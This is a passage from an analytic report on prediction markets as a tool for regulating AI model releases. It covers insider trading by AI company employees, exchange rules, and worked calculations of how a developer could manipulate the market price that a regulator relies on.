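1. With access to inside information, they must beat public forecasts of things like release dates and the test scores of unreleased models.
2. They must forecast events related to catastrophe, such as smaller biosecurity failures or how much an AI system can speed up the training of another.
3. They must do better on these questions than superforecasters or prediction markets.

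Success would still be only indirect evidence of how well these markets predict disasters. Abaluck's sample question is whether releasing a future model without extra biological safeguards would lead to an incident with at least a million deaths. If the answer leads to a pause, it can't be tested, just as a forecast about a model that is refused release can't be. The question also requires the model to have contributed substantially to the incident, and Fradkin and colleagues would keep that kind of causal claim out of a contract.

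### Trading by AI company staff

Some employees have apparently used public markets without permission. *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (Tech Times, 2026) cites a WIRED report that OpenAI dismissed an employee in February 2026 for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades. Its policy forbids staff from using non-public information in outside markets.

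The analytics firm Unusual Whales also found 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts on Polymarket, a prediction market where anyone can see the trades but not the traders' names. In one case, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI announced its web browser. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that any account holders worked for OpenAI.

US authorities have brought a criminal case over similar conduct, though the bets were about search rankings, not AI models. They accuse a Google security engineer of using inside information to make more than $1 million on Polymarket (ABC News, *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M*, 2026). According to CryptoPotato's *Google Engineer Accused of Turning Secret Search Data Into a $1.2M Polymarket*, the complaint alleges that he looked at confidential data and, about three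 hours later, bet that a singer would top a Google list when market prices implied almost no chance of it. Google put him on leave, according to Android Authority's *A Google employee allegedly used insider info to manipulate Polymarket bets*.

Prosecutors charged a Google engineer with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering over alleged insider trading on Polymarket. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator for these markets, filed a civil case against him under the Commodity Exchange Act. His lawyers asked the court on 2 September to dismiss the criminal charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), citing WIRED.

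The exchanges have rules too. Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, bans anyone with direct influence over an event from trading on it, and in April it fined and suspended three political candidates who had bet on their own races. It has also announced that traders in some sensitive markets must disclose their employer, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (*Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機*, 2026). The wider law is unsettled, and in mid-October US regulators and states were still in dispute over prediction markets, according to Stephanie (*Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*, 2026).

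The engineer in the first example would therefore risk her job and possibly prosecution for a $5,000 profit, and Kalshi's rule would exclude her if she could affect the release. An internal market avoids much of this because the company authorises the trading, but the company then controls who sees the price. To use employees' knowledge, a regulator would need a law that protects employees when they trade and gives the regulator access to the prices.

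### Buying the price that a regulator watches

The developer could trade as well. Ford and Koch used an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell, based on the logarithmic rule described earlier. A trader who moves the price from *p* to *q* receives

*b* × ln(*q*/*p*) if the event happens, and *b* × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it does not,

where *b* sets the scale of the market and a negative amount is a loss. Traders thus gain on average by correcting the price and lose by making it worse.

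Suppose *b* is $1 million, the price is correct at 30 cents, and the regulator will allow release if the final price is at most 10 cents. If the developer pushes the price down to 10 cents, it loses $1.1 million if the harm happens and gains about $251,000 if it doesn't, for an average loss of $154,000. That loss is too small to deter a developer whose release is worth $1 billion, just as a small score was when the developer's own forecast decided the release. To make the trade unprofitable, *b* would have to be about $6.5 billion. If the market opened at 50 cents, its sponsor could then lose up to $4.5 billion.

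In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues study what happens when other traders know about such a stake. In their model, the trader with the stake trades first and another trader follows. The market price can still end up reflecting everything both traders know, because the first trader can make an expensive trade to prove their honesty.

For the release, let *b* be $1 billion and suppose the other traders think the risk is equally likely to be 5% or 30%. The market opens at 17.5 cents. If a developer with a safe model just moves the price to 5 cents, nobody should believe it, since a developer with a dangerous model could do the same and give up only $324 million on average compared with an honest trade. If the developer with the safe model instead pushes the price down to about 0.47 cents, it gives up only about $74 million on average, while copying it would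 cost a developer with a dangerous model the full $1 billion. The next trader can infer that the model is safe and move the price back up to 5 cents, and the regulator allows the release.

A developer needs a lot of money to prove its honesty this way, because the safe developer would lose $3.6 billion on its trade if the harm happened after all. The model also has other equilibria, in which the first trader makes the same trade whatever it knows, so the other traders learn nothing from it. If they aren't sure whether the first trader has a stake, a large enough stake makes full disclosure impossible. A regulator should therefore make developers declare their trades, which is difficult on a market with anonymous accounts.

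### When other traders correct the price

Anyone who knows that the risk is 30% can profit by trading against the developer. If the developer pushes the price to 10 cents, a trader who moves it back to 30 cents expects to gain the same $154,000 that the developer lost. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) shows that manipulation can make prices more accurate on average, because it gives other traders more reason to become informed. In the paper's model, these traders are uncertain what price the manipulator wants, and more uncertainty about it can improve accuracy.

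A laboratory experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter supports the argument. Half the traders earned a bonus for high prices, but the others accepted lower prices, and the market was no less accurate. Chen, Gao and colleagues point out that the bonus depended on the median price over the whole session, whereas only the final price counts in their own model. With *b* at $1 million, the fictional developer could push the price back down 100 times for about $15 million, so it could easily afford to make the last trade. A regulator could make this harder by using the average price over several weeks.

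The opponents also need a way to find out the truth. Outsiders can study opinion polls before an election, but they can't study a failed test that a developer has kept secret. The employees who know about it could correct the price, but company policies and exchange rules are designed to keep them from trading.

False prices also do not always disappear quickly. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, placed manipulative trades and found that the effects had partly faded but were still detectable 60 days later. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more trading and an outside source of probability estimates. A market on a single unreleased model might have few traders, little trading and no outside estimates.
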